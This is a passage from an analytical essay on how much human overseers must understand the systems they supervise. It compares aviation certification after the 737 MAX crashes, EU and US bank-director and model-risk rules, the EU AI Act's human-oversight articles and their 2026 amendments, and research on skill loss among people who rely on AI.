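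The next day's crew had no such help, and the previous captain had not recorded using the cut-out switches. The two pilots had more than 5,100 and 4,200 hours on 737s. They countered MCAS more than 20 times amid confusing warnings before losing control. Knowing about MCAS would have given them a better chance of recognising the fault, but comparing the two crews isn't enough to show how much better.

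Knowing about MCAS was not enough in Ethiopia. After the first crash, the FAA had ordered airlines to add instructions for this kind of fault to the flight manual, and Boeing had told the airlines about MCAS. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the crew cut power to the stabiliser, then tried to move it with the hand wheel but could not. The force needed rises with speed and with how far the stabiliser is out of position, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the training syllabus did not specifically cover this. Power to the stabiliser later came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

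An earlier accident also supports the case for practice. After a 737 lost cabin pressure and crashed in Greece in 2005, the FAA required crews to put on oxygen masks whenever the altitude warning sounded. An FAA inspector was later aboard a 737 when the warning sounded, and the crew did not put on their masks. The FAA eventually required a briefing before the first flight of each day.

### What changed after the crashes

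In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to give the FAA details of any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. Flight manuals must describe such systems and tell pilots what to do if one malfunctions. For design features whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, the FAA may not delegate compliance findings until it has checked the assumptions about human behaviour. The agency must also approve individual members of ODA units and assign advisors to them.

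These rules directly address what went wrong on the MAX by making the regulator examine assumptions like the four-second one before it decides whom to trust with the rest of the work. But they still depend on a company recognising and disclosing the relevant system, and on FAA staff being able to tell when a disclosure is incomplete.

The FAA made fewer concessions to Boeing when it recertified the MAX in November 2020. According to HSToday, it kept the findings on the design changes for itself. It also brought in a technical advisory board to check whether FAA specialists had reviewed the major issues, according to Union College. The revised MCAS compares readings from both sensors, activates only once per event and lets pilots override it with the control column. Pilots must also train in a simulator. However, the Senate Commerce Committee found that during the recertification Boeing inappropriately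 influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

Progress since then has been slow. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations in the 2021 report by the DOT Office of Inspector General, but two were still open in June 2026. One is to update the FAA's rules for changed aircraft to deal with new technology, and the other is to set proper procedures for the group that assesses pilot training. Both concern weaknesses that helped MCAS get through certification.

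The FAA's oversight of Boeing's factories has also been a problem. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight, and that October the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found the FAA's production oversight ineffective. The FAA still delegates work to Boeing. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from 1 June. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates, the final approval for each aircraft before delivery. Boeing and FAA inspectors were to issue them in alternate weeks. The FAA had taken over this work for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022.

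### What EASA asks of people who supervise AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has begun to set out what people need to understand when aviation software uses machine learning. Its concept paper of March 2024 covers two levels of AI. At Level 1, the system assists a person, for example by suggesting a route. At Level 2, the person and the system work as a team, and the system may decide and act while the person supervises and can override it. EASA left more autonomous systems for later.

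EASA wants different explanations for different overseers. Pilots and air traffic controllers need information they can use during the task, at a level of detail that suits the situation and their expertise, and early enough to act on. The system should also warn them when it is operating outside the conditions it was designed for. Engineers, regulators and accident investigators need a deeper account of how the model produces its results, along with records from its use. Organisations that use these systems should adapt their training, and licensing should account for the AI's particular characteristics.

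In November 2025, EASA proposed turning this approach into detailed specifications, with guidance on how to meet them. The consultation ran until February 2026, and EASA planned a second proposal to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. The EU AI Act leaves most regulation of aircraft to aviation law, but future aviation rules must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account.

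MCAS contained no machine learning, but if similar requirements had applied to it, pilots would have learned that it existed and how it could fail. EASA's approach is weaker on how much they must understand, because it asks for suitable explanations and training without setting a general pass mark or response time. That is reasonable for guidance that covers everything from maintenance to air traffic control. For each system, the developer must propose what is sufficient and the regulator must judge the proposal. A regulator who knows too little about machine learning could accept a poor explanation of an AI system, as the FAA accepted Boeing's description of MCAS.

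## Bank directors must know enough to challenge

A bank's board of directors oversees specialists in lending, trading, accounting, computer security and financial crime, who know more about their own work than the board does. No director could master all of these fields. Bank supervisors therefore expect directors to question the specialists, recognise a weak answer, and refuse a proposal if they have to, but not to be able to do the work themselves.

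Suppose a bank has lent £10 billion in mortgages and its managers want to lend more. A statistical model predicts that the bank will lose 1% of the money, or £100 million. The bank could cover that loss, because it has £500 million of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first. A director who could not build such a model can still ask which years its data came from. If house prices rose throughout those years, the director can ask for an estimate that assumes a fall. If that estimate is 6%, the bank would lose £600 million and be insolvent.

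To ask this, the director has to know that mortgage losses depend on house prices and that a model can go badly wrong in conditions its data did not include, which is much less than the model's builders know. Judging the reply is harder, because the managers might say that house prices have never fallen far across the whole country at once, and a director who knows little about past housing crashes may accept that. The FAA had the same difficulty when Boeing told it that nobody needed to consider the combined effect of the changes to the 737.

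### What EU law requires of directors

Article 91 of the Capital Requirements Directive, the EU law on how banks must govern themselves, requires directors to have sufficient knowledge, skills and experience for their duties at all times. They must also have a good reputation and act with "independence of mind". The board as a whole must be able to understand the bank's activities and main risks. The bank is mainly responsible for checking that its directors and board meet these requirements, but supervisors can block an appointment or remove a director.

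Two EU agencies, the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), set out these requirements in joint guidelines, which the EBA lists as in force. The agencies proposed a revision in February 2026, and the EBA's *Public Hearing* (2026) gives the end of February 2027 as the target for the final text.

Under the draft from ESMA and EBA (2026), each director needs an up-to-date understanding of the bank's business and risks, at a level that matches their responsibilities. This includes understanding areas that a colleague is directly responsible for. Directors with a supervisory role must be able to challenge executives' decisions constructively. The draft warns against judging directors only by their degrees or years of service, because what they learned at work depends on the jobs they held.

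The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, nevertheless uses years of service as a starting point. The ECB's *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2021) sets levels of experience at which it will normally presume that a candidate knows enough:

| Role | Recent experience |
|---|---|
| Chief executive | Ten years in banking or finance, much of it in senior management |
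| Other executive director | Five years in senior management in banking or finance |
| Chair of the supervisory side of the board | Ten relevant years, much of it in senior management, plus significant theoretical knowledge of banking or a similar field |
| Other non-executive director | Three relevant years in high-level management, including theoretical knowledge of banking |

A candidate with less experience can still qualify if the bank gives good reasons, such as a specialism the board lacks or a plan for training. The ECB can interview candidates and has made a practice of interviewing new chief executives and chairs of the most important banks. Banks must report any new fact that could change the assessment, according to the ECB's *Fit and proper* (2026), which still refers to the 2021 guide. The guide does not bind banks. The ECB is reviewing its supervisory publications and has reclassified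 its guidance to emphasise this, according to Banque de France's *ECB streamlines supervisory guidance to improve clarity and transparency* (2026).

These checks are much looser than a nuclear licensing examination. A director doesn't have to answer 75 questions or handle a simulated banking crisis, and ten years in senior posts is only indirect evidence that someone would notice a bad loan book. But an examination for directors would be hard to design, because their most important decisions may concern products or risks that did not exist when the examiners wrote the questions.

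A director's knowledge can go out of date as technology changes. Article 5(4) of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires directors to actively keep up enough knowledge and skill to understand and assess technology risk and its effect on the business. They must also take regular training in proportion to that risk. Like Article 91, DORA does not specify how much knowledge is enough.

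### Competence that a board holds together

The draft guidelines list 14 areas that a board's members must cover between them, including accounting, risk management, the bank's main activities and the law. Information technology is on the list, and the 2026 draft adds the requirements of the EU AI Act to it. The agencies write that a "thorough understanding" of the bank's AI applications and their risks is essential for the board. The list itself requires only an "appropriate" understanding, which is more realistic for part-time directors.

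A board could use collective competence as an excuse to leave each subject to one person. If only one director understands computer security, nobody else can tell when that director is wrong. The draft therefore calls for enough knowledgeable members in each area to allow a discussion. It also applies most of the collective criteria separately to the executives and to the directors who supervise them, so a finance chief's expertise doesn't make up for supervising directors who can't read the accounts.

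A board must also be willing to use what it knows, but the people who know a bank best have often worked there. A former chief executive who becomes chair understands the business but may have to judge their own earlier decisions. ESMA and EBA consider a waiting period appropriate in such cases, which makes the chair more independent but their knowledge somewhat less current.

Formal independence, meaning a lack of ties to the bank, is only a rough guide to how a director will behave. The EACB, which represents Europe's cooperative banks, objects that the draft confuses formal independence with independence of mind. Members of a cooperative bank elect directors from among themselves, so many directors have ties to the bank. The association is right that a director without ties may be timid. Still, a supervisor can check a candidate's ties before the appointment, but may not notice a director's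 timidity until a crisis.

### Effective challenge

Banks also use specialist staff to question the statistical models on which they base loans, prices and capital. In the United States, the main statement of how to do this was for 15 years the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks. The guidance made "effective challenge" its guiding principle, defining it as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. It named three things on which effective challenge depends:

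- Incentives: the challengers do better work if they are separate from the developers, and if pay and company culture reward them for finding problems.
- Competence: they need technical knowledge and modelling skills.
- Influence: they need explicit authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers, or nobody will act on what they find.

These closely match three of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight: fitting intentions, epistemic access and causal power. Bank supervisors reached a similar view from experience.

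The 2011 guidance pointed out that people who use a model every day know the business and may notice odd results, but tend to look only at the parts that affect their own performance or pay. They are also less likely to question a result that benefits them. A loan officer with a sales target, for instance, will complain sooner about a model that rejects too many good customers than about one that accepts too many bad ones. The guidance therefore advised banks to seek criticism from outside the business line as well.

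Directors were less directly involved. They were to set up a framework for managing model risk, decide how much of that risk to tolerate and receive regular reports, while senior managers ensured effective challenge. The people with the technical knowledge could work several levels below the board. If a bank hired outsiders to test a model, someone at the bank still had to be able to understand and evaluate the results, much as an intelligent customer does in the nuclear industry.

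In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance with a shorter text. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge and still requires expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about change, but it drops the section on boards and says less about pay and culture. It also says the quality of a model's validation, the testing of whether it works as expected, depends on how rigorous the review is rather than on the reviewers' position in the organisation.

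The revision also says that validators may be unable to judge some models from theory. For those, it suggests that interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical. This relaxes what validators must understand, but they must still compare a model's predictions with what later happens. A bank can do that for loan losses, though it may have to wait several years for the results.

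The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The document says it will be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

It also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, calling both "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a neural network that estimates the chance of default, but not an AI agent that reads loan applications and drafts decisions. Banks must decide for themselves how to govern such an agent. The agencies said in April that they planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

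The exclusion leaves banks with the least guidance on the systems that their directors and validators are likely to find hardest to understand. There is still a reasonable argument for waiting. The guidance defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and its tests suit numbers that a bank can compare with later events. They fit an agent's written advice or chain of actions less well.

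### A respectable board that did not challenge

The board of the British bank HBOS looked sound on paper. Halifax and the Bank of Scotland merged to form HBOS in 2001, and it grew quickly by lending to property developers and other companies, relying heavily on short-term borrowing. It nearly collapsed in 2008 and survived through a government rescue and a takeover by Lloyds TSB. Its corporate lending division alone recorded about £25 billion of loan losses between 2008 and 2011.

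The non-executive directors had held senior positions in other businesses, and the Financial Services Authority, then the regulator, had approved them. But Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that they lacked the experience or expertise to identify many of the bank's core risks. It called the board's governance a "triumph of process over purpose". The former chairman had defended the board's record to the commission, so the directors may have believed that they were challenging the executives.

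The bank's own risk managers could not make up for this. According to the commission, successive heads of risk had too little experience of risk work, the lending divisions held most of the power, and the heads of risk knew that their next promotion would probably be elsewhere in the bank. HBOS therefore lacked the competence, influence and incentives needed for effective challenge. More banking knowledge on the board would probably have helped but might not have been enough, because the corporate division made the largest losses even though a career banker ran it.

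### Do expert boards do better?

In *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence* (2009), Harald Hau and Marcel Thum used the education and careers of 592 supervisory board members to measure how competent the boards of Germany's 29 largest banks were. Directors of state-owned banks had much less financial experience than directors of private banks. Banks whose boards had less financial competence also tended to lose more in the financial crisis.

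The result supports a minimum standard, but 29 banks is a small sample and the state-owned ones differed in other ways. Politicians often sat on their boards. Several of these banks had borrowed heavily before their state guarantees ended in 2005, and then invested in American mortgage securities. State ownership may have led to both boards that lacked expertise and risky investments, in which case replacing the directors would have prevented only some of the losses.

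Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson found something close to the opposite in the United States. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014) examines independent directors at American banks and counts those with backgrounds such as banking or corporate finance as experts. Before the crisis, banks with more of these experts took more risk, by both balance-sheet and share-price measures, and performed slightly better than other banks. They performed much worse during the crisis.

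The researchers think the experts backed greater risk because it looked good for shareholders at the time. Their tests did not support the explanation that powerful chief executives had picked friendly experts to approve their plans. Banks with risky plans may also have recruited experts to help with them. Neither study assigned directors to banks at random, so neither can show how the same bank would have fared with a different board.

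Both results can be true. The German study compares boards with very different amounts of financial experience, and some directors may have known too little to recognise the danger in what their bank was buying. The American directors probably understood the business well enough, and extra expertise may have made them more comfortable with complicated risks. Knowledge also helps a board pursue its aims, so a more knowledgeable board may take more risk if it aims to raise returns for shareholders, who keep the gains but can lose no more than they invested.

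Experts can also share a mistaken belief. Most people in American finance had seen years of profits from mortgages, so another financier on a board would not necessarily have brought a different opinion. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) warns that risk estimates can become too optimistic when times are good, and recommends checking models carefully in those periods. At such times, a board would need people who know enough to see the danger and who lose nothing by pointing it out.

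An AI company could have the same problem. A senior engineer may be best able to question an AI system's work, but may also have a bonus or a deadline that depends on accepting it. Testing the engineer's knowledge would not reveal this conflict of interest, so the company would also need to check who pays and promotes its overseers and what happened the last time one of them objected.

### Challenge needs someone who can answer

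The banking standard could work well for a hospital board that oversees a head-scan tool. The board needs radiologists and statisticians who can test the tool. Its directors don't need to read scans, but at least a few of them should be able to notice if the test sample was too small.

Directors can know less than specialists because they can rely on them. The board relies on validators, who rely in part on the developers' account of the model, and someone in this chain has to understand the work well enough to find a mistake. The knowledge can be spread across a group, and Bodkin and colleagues would allow this for AI development teams too, as long as each key aspect has a responsible person who understands it. If AI does so much of the work that nobody on the team understands these aspects, the directors can still ask good questions, but they will have no reliable way to tell whether the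 answers are true.

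## The EU AI Act asks overseers to understand capacities and limits

Nuclear, aviation and banking rules each deal with one industry, so rule-makers could start from a particular job and work out what the person doing it has to know. The EU AI Act covers many jobs. The high-risk uses listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include CV sorting, exam scoring, loan decisions and safety components in robot-assisted surgery. The Act's one general competence standard for all of these is that overseers should be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations.

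The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Aidoc is the provider of its head-scan tool, and a hospital that uses the tool is a deployer. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and Article 26 specifies whom deployers must assign to oversee them. Article 4, on general AI literacy, applies to both providers and deployers and is not limited to high-risk systems.

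### Five abilities and the knowledge they require

Article 14(4), as it stands on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists five things that providers must enable overseers to do.

The EU AI Act asks overseers to properly understand a system's relevant capacities and limitations, and to be able to monitor it and detect anomalies and unexpected performance. To do this, they need to know about the system, including what performance to expect. For example, a radiologist can't learn a head-scan tool's error rate from her own cases, so someone has to give her the figures.

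The Act asks overseers to remain aware of automation bias. This takes some knowledge of human psychology, which a short training session could probably provide. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming this bias in the Act. The wording requires only awareness, and a person can know about the bias and still give in to it.

**Interpreting the output correctly.** The weakest tool in the Stockholm study found about 107 bleeds and made 110 false marks, so a mark was wrong about as often as it was right. In a hospital where fewer of the scanned patients have a bleed, a larger share of the same tool's marks would be wrong. A radiologist who doesn't know this may treat a mark as much stronger evidence than it is.

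**Disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system.** To do this well, an overseer has to recognise a wrong output, which usually takes domain knowledge. Article 14(4) doesn't explicitly mention domain knowledge, but a non-binding guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, says that the people who make the final decision should have proper training in the work that the system supports. Overseers also need to know which outputs they can reverse, such as a rejected job application, and which they can't, such as a dose of insulin that a patient has already received.

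**Intervene or stop the system safely.** The provider has to design a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a safe state, and the overseer has to know when to use it and what happens when the system stops. In one of AESIA's examples, an AI runs an insulin pump. Stopping the pump prevents an overdose but also cuts off the patient's insulin, so the overseer needs another way to give it.

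None of this requires an overseer to know how the system works internally, although Article 14(4) mentions interpretation tools as a possible aid to reading its output.

The word "relevant" narrows the standard further, so a hospital that scans only adults can ignore how its tool performs on children. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" applies to all five abilities, and a provider might argue from it that a tool which only marks images does not need an elaborate stop procedure. The phrase can also make the standard stricter, because Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

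In practice, the provider is the first to decide what is relevant, because it knows the system best and writes the instructions. It may leave out a weakness it considers unimportant, much as Boeing failed to flag MCAS to the FAA, and the overseer may have no easy way to discover the weakness.

### How providers and deployers share the duty

Article 14 requires providers to make it possible for overseers to understand the system, but it does not make providers responsible for whether a particular overseer does. Providers can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, a provider could supply clear error figures and a working override button, and a hospital could still assign oversight to someone unfamiliar with either.

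Article 26 is meant to prevent that. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This covers much of what Sterz and colleagues consider essential for effective oversight. Competence and training help overseers understand the situation, authority lets them change it, and support could include enough time to do the job. But the sentence does not mention conflicts of interest, which bank supervisors treat as a separate danger.

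The Act does not define "necessary". The most sensible reading is that overseers need whatever competence the five abilities require in their work, including domain knowledge. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their staff and resources, so a hospital could have radiologists check individual scans while a safety team tracks the tool's error rate.

Deployers have other duties that support this second kind of oversight. They must monitor the system using the provider's instructions and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk covered by the Act, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following financial rules on internal governance, so how well a bank monitors the system may depend partly on whether its board knows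 enough to challenge its managers.

### Two people must confirm a biometric match

The Act is more specific about systems that identify people at a distance, such as cameras with facial recognition. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum by treating the requirement as disproportionate. The exemption therefore covers some of the uses where a false match could do the most harm, for example by leading to an arrest.

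The word "separately" is important. Suppose each verifier confirms one false match in ten. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only one false match in a hundred, but the second verifier adds nothing if the two always make the same mistakes.

In Stockholm, the second human reader missed eight bleeds, all of which the first had also missed. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed only about one. Some bleeds are probably hard for anyone to see, and some faces may be equally hard to tell apart. Requiring two verifiers reduces the risk from one being careless, but it can't make up for knowledge that both lack.

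### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Before then, Article 4 required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among the people who operate AI for them. AI literacy means the skills, knowledge and understanding to use AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities and risks.

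Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows that organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" but do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that a strict duty would not suit every organisation and added to the burden on smaller businesses in particular.

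The old Article 4 was already fairly weak, because an organisation that had done its best could comply even if some employees learned little. But the word "sufficient" gave regulators something to measure training against, and the amendment removed it. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises it, must recommend common objectives. These could make the duty more concrete.

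The disclaimer about individual levels of AI literacy applies only to Article 4. An employee who uses a chatbot to draft emails does not have to reach any set level, but Article 26 will still require the overseer of a high-risk system to have the "necessary competence".

That duty does not apply yet. The *AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence** page, from Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the new dates:

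- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring. The original date was August 2026.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The original date was August 2027.

Until then, Article 4 is the only one of the three articles that applies. The hospital in Stockholm therefore has to support its staff's AI literacy, but the Act does not yet require it to assign a competent overseer to a head-scan tool.

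For some products, the Commission may also limit Article 14 where other EU law protects people at least as well. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so a hospital would still need competent overseers even if medical device law replaced some of the vendor's duties.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments are more cosmetic than real and mainly buy time, leaving excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. The Act can be too demanding even though its competence standard is loose, because a vague duty can be expensive to meet when nobody knows how much is enough. According to the amending regulation, compliance has been harder than expected partly because technical standards were late.

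### The oversight standard is still a draft

Those technical standards could give "properly understand" a more precise meaning. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that authorities presume a system meets the Act's requirements if it complies with a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal. An authority that disagrees has to prove its case. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI, including one on human oversight.

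The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, while the rest were still in development.

The oversight standard reached public consultation in Germany in August 2026. The contents list in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, includes the time an overseer has to react, testing for automation bias, training material, and ways to keep biometric reviewers independent of each other. The only heading about competency concerns those reviewers. In *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), the German technology association VDE had expected the standard to make providers state in their instructions what competence overseers need. Such a statement would help a hospital, although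 the provider would still choose the level of competence.

The German consultation on the draft closed on 7 October, according to DIN. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards with a positive consultation result could skip the usual final vote, leaving comments from the consultation for the next version. The standard may therefore be published with known faults. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how the standards bodies work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Once the standards bodies publish the oversight standard, the Commission must check that it reflects the law before listing it.

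The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) also leave open how much an overseer must understand. They explain which systems count as high-risk but do not cover how to meet the requirements, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the guidelines, adding a human to the process does not stop a system from being high-risk.

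AESIA's more practical guide recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately gives wrong outputs to test whether people trust it too much. A hospital could do this by showing radiologists old scans with known bleeds and removing the tool's marks from some of them. AESIA also recommends evaluating what people have learned after training, though neither recommendation is binding.

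### Should the Act include a test?

The Act leaves much more open than the rules for nuclear power, aviation and banking:

| | Nuclear power (US) | Aircraft certification (US) | Banking (EU) | High-risk AI (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees what | Operators oversee a reactor and its automatic equipment | FAA staff oversee a manufacturer's employees who approve designs | Directors oversee a bank's managers and specialists | People chosen by the deployer oversee an AI system |
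| What they must know | How the plant works, how it fails and how to run it by hand | Enough to choose what to delegate and notice a wrong finding | The bank's business and main risks, well enough to challenge managers | The system's relevant capacities and limits, how to read its output, and when to override or stop it |
| How competence is tested | Written examination with an 80% pass mark, and an operating test | The FAA approves individual delegates and audits their work | The bank assesses directors, and the supervisor may review them | No test |
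| How it is renewed | Retesting in cycles of up to two years; six-year licence | The FAA periodically renews the manufacturer's authorisation | Directors must stay competent, and banks must report relevant changes | No set interval |
| What happens on failure | The candidate gets no licence and must wait to reapply | The FAA can take work back from the manufacturer | The supervisor can block or remove a director | The deployer must suspend a risky system, but no set procedure removes an unfit overseer |

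The AI Act does not require an outside authority to approve the person who oversees a hiring tool, whereas a public authority can reject individuals under the three older regimes.

There are good reasons for this openness. No single examination could test both a recruiter and a surgeon, and writing one for every kind of high-risk system would take years, and the systems would change in the meantime. Many overseers already have a relevant qualification. A radiologist, for example, has passed medical examinations and mainly needs to learn about the tool. A fixed pass mark can also be misleading, as it was at Three Mile Island.

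An authority can't easily tell whether a deployer has complied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing is poorly suited to requirements such as Article 14's. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, similarly argues that regulators can see that a company assigned someone and provided training, but not whether that person can really override the system when necessary. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but the point is sound. A hospital could have a signed attendance sheet for every radiologist and still not know how many of them would notice a bleed the AI missed. Some critics go further and say that people cannot perform the oversight the Act requires.

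High-risk systems vary, which is a good argument against giving every overseer the same examination but a weaker one against testing them at all. Under Part 53 of the US nuclear rules, companies whose plants do not depend on their operators design their own training and examinations, and the NRC approves the programme. An AI deployer could similarly choose a test suited to its system, set a pass mark in advance and keep the results for inspectors. For a head-scan tool, the test could be the forced-error exercise, with a pass mark based on the share of unmarked bleeds a radiologist finds. Inspectors would then have evidence of what overseers can do, and could challenge a hospital that had set the mark too low.

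## Some proposals require understanding without AI help

Two proposals from 2026 would add the test of understanding that the EU AI Act leaves out, and neither would let people use AI to answer it. One sets a general minimum level of understanding for people who supervise AI-assisted work, such as doctors and programmers. The other applies to researchers who use AI to build new AI systems, and would halt their project if they could not explain it.

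### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

People who rely on AI can produce better work while understanding less of it. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that an overseer's understanding must not fall below a minimum, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. An overseer who meets it has three capacities:

- Verification: finding the faults in an output that looks plausible, such as a contradiction or an unsupported step.
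- Reconstruction: working out under time pressure, without an AI summary, what the task assumes and how its parts depend on each other.
- Boundary awareness: recognising when evidence is missing or the risk is too high to continue, and passing the decision to someone else.

Lin and colleagues hold that strength in one capacity cannot make up for weakness in another. A doctor might be excellent at diagnosis but fail to notice that a crucial blood test is missing, and so never ask for it. The capacities do overlap, since anyone who can work out a diagnosis from scratch will catch many wrong ones by comparison. But a combined test score can still hide a serious gap, as it could in the nuclear licensing examination before Three Mile Island.

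The threshold depends on the job. A programmer must know what a program assumes, which conditions must always hold and how it can fail, but does not have to memorise the language's syntax. A programmer below this threshold can only ask the AI to try again when the program fails. In an online shop, one condition that must always hold might be that nobody pays twice for the same order. An examiner could plant a bug that breaks this rule and ask the programmer to find the cause.

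In healthcare, the overseer must be able to list the illnesses that could explain a patient's symptoms, spot contradictions and know when to call for help. Lin and colleagues suggest testing this with patient records that contain planted errors and with cases that have no AI summary. They say that doctors would not have to diagnose patients without AI, but this is close to what the tasks require, because a doctor who can list the possible illnesses unaided and say what evidence would distinguish them has already done much of the diagnosis.

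### Why take the AI away?

Finished work can be a misleading guide to what its author knows. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, 2026) found that students who used ChatGPT scored 89% on programming tasks, against 69% for students who did not. When later asked to recall what they had worked on, the ChatGPT users scored 41% and the others 53%. Recall is not the same as the ability to catch errors, but it is hard to check a program from memory without remembering its design.

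*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) came closer to the test that Lin and colleagues propose. Its 35 participants wrote one short program themselves and another with an AI chatbot, then looked for bugs that the researchers had planted in each. On average they found 11% more bugs in the code they had written themselves and finished 20% faster, which is a fairly small difference. Participants who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task had clearly worse understanding, so testing people is a better way to judge their understanding than knowing that they used AI.

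The kind of AI tool may also matter. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur and colleagues (2026) asked students what parts of their own code were for and what would happen if the code changed. According to Oertel and colleagues, students who had used a coding agent, which does more of the work by itself than a chatbot, did substantially worse than chatbot users on questions about recall and purpose.

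One objection is that overseers will have AI help at work, so testing them without it is unrealistic. Lin and colleagues reply that the test measures recovery, meaning whether a person can still reason when the AI is absent, late or wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, similarly argue that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person can "independently see into the loop". The reply is convincing where the overseer's only help comes from the system under supervision, because that help may fail when the system does. It is weaker where the overseer will have a separate, reliable tool. For example, a pharmacist who checks doses with a calculator does not need to be tested on long division every year.

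### Does oversight collapse suddenly?

Lin and colleagues give no figure for the threshold. They describe the concept as "abstract by design", so that each profession can work out its own version. A hospital that adopted it would know what kinds of question to ask its doctors, but not how many they had to get right or how often to test them.

They also claim that oversight often fails suddenly at the threshold instead of weakening gradually. They argue that a working AI compensates for the gaps in an overseer's knowledge, so nobody notices them until something unusual happens and the overseer can't work out what went wrong. This explains why a failure could come as a surprise, but it doesn't show that the overseer's ability fell suddenly, and they present no measurements showing that it did.

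A gradual loss of skill could still make oversight deteriorate quickly, though not all at once. If diagnosing a fault takes ten steps and the overseer has to get all of them right, someone who gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed in about 60% of cases. At 90% per step, the success rate falls to about 35%, and at 80% it falls to about 11%.

Some mathematical models do contain a tipping point. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), Huang and Vishnoi model a person whose skill grows with practice and fades when the AI does the work. If the person always delegates the same share of tasks, skill settles at a single level. If the person delegates more whenever the AI does better, they end up with either full skill and no delegation or no skill and complete delegation. A small difference at the start can determine which outcome they reach. But skill still changes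 gradually toward either outcome, and Huang and Vishnoi did not fit the model to real people.

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) reports a sharper drop. In its simulation, human capability settles at 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the AI has 85% of an expert's ability, but at only 0.16 when it has 90%. These figures compare worlds with different AI systems and do not show one person losing a skill overnight. The drop also depends on random variation in the simulation. Without it, the skilled state loses stability smoothly. Park and colleagues set the rate of forgetting in each of four fields, including medicine and aviation, from a single measurement of decline, which cannot show whether the loss was sudden or gradual.

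Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, predict that unaided performance holds up for a while and then drops sharply. They accept that a strictly linear decline would refute their theory. They propose testing the same people repeatedly without AI. Each person's results would have to be examined separately, because if people's performance drops at different times, the group average can look like a smooth decline. Nobody has yet run this test on their theory.

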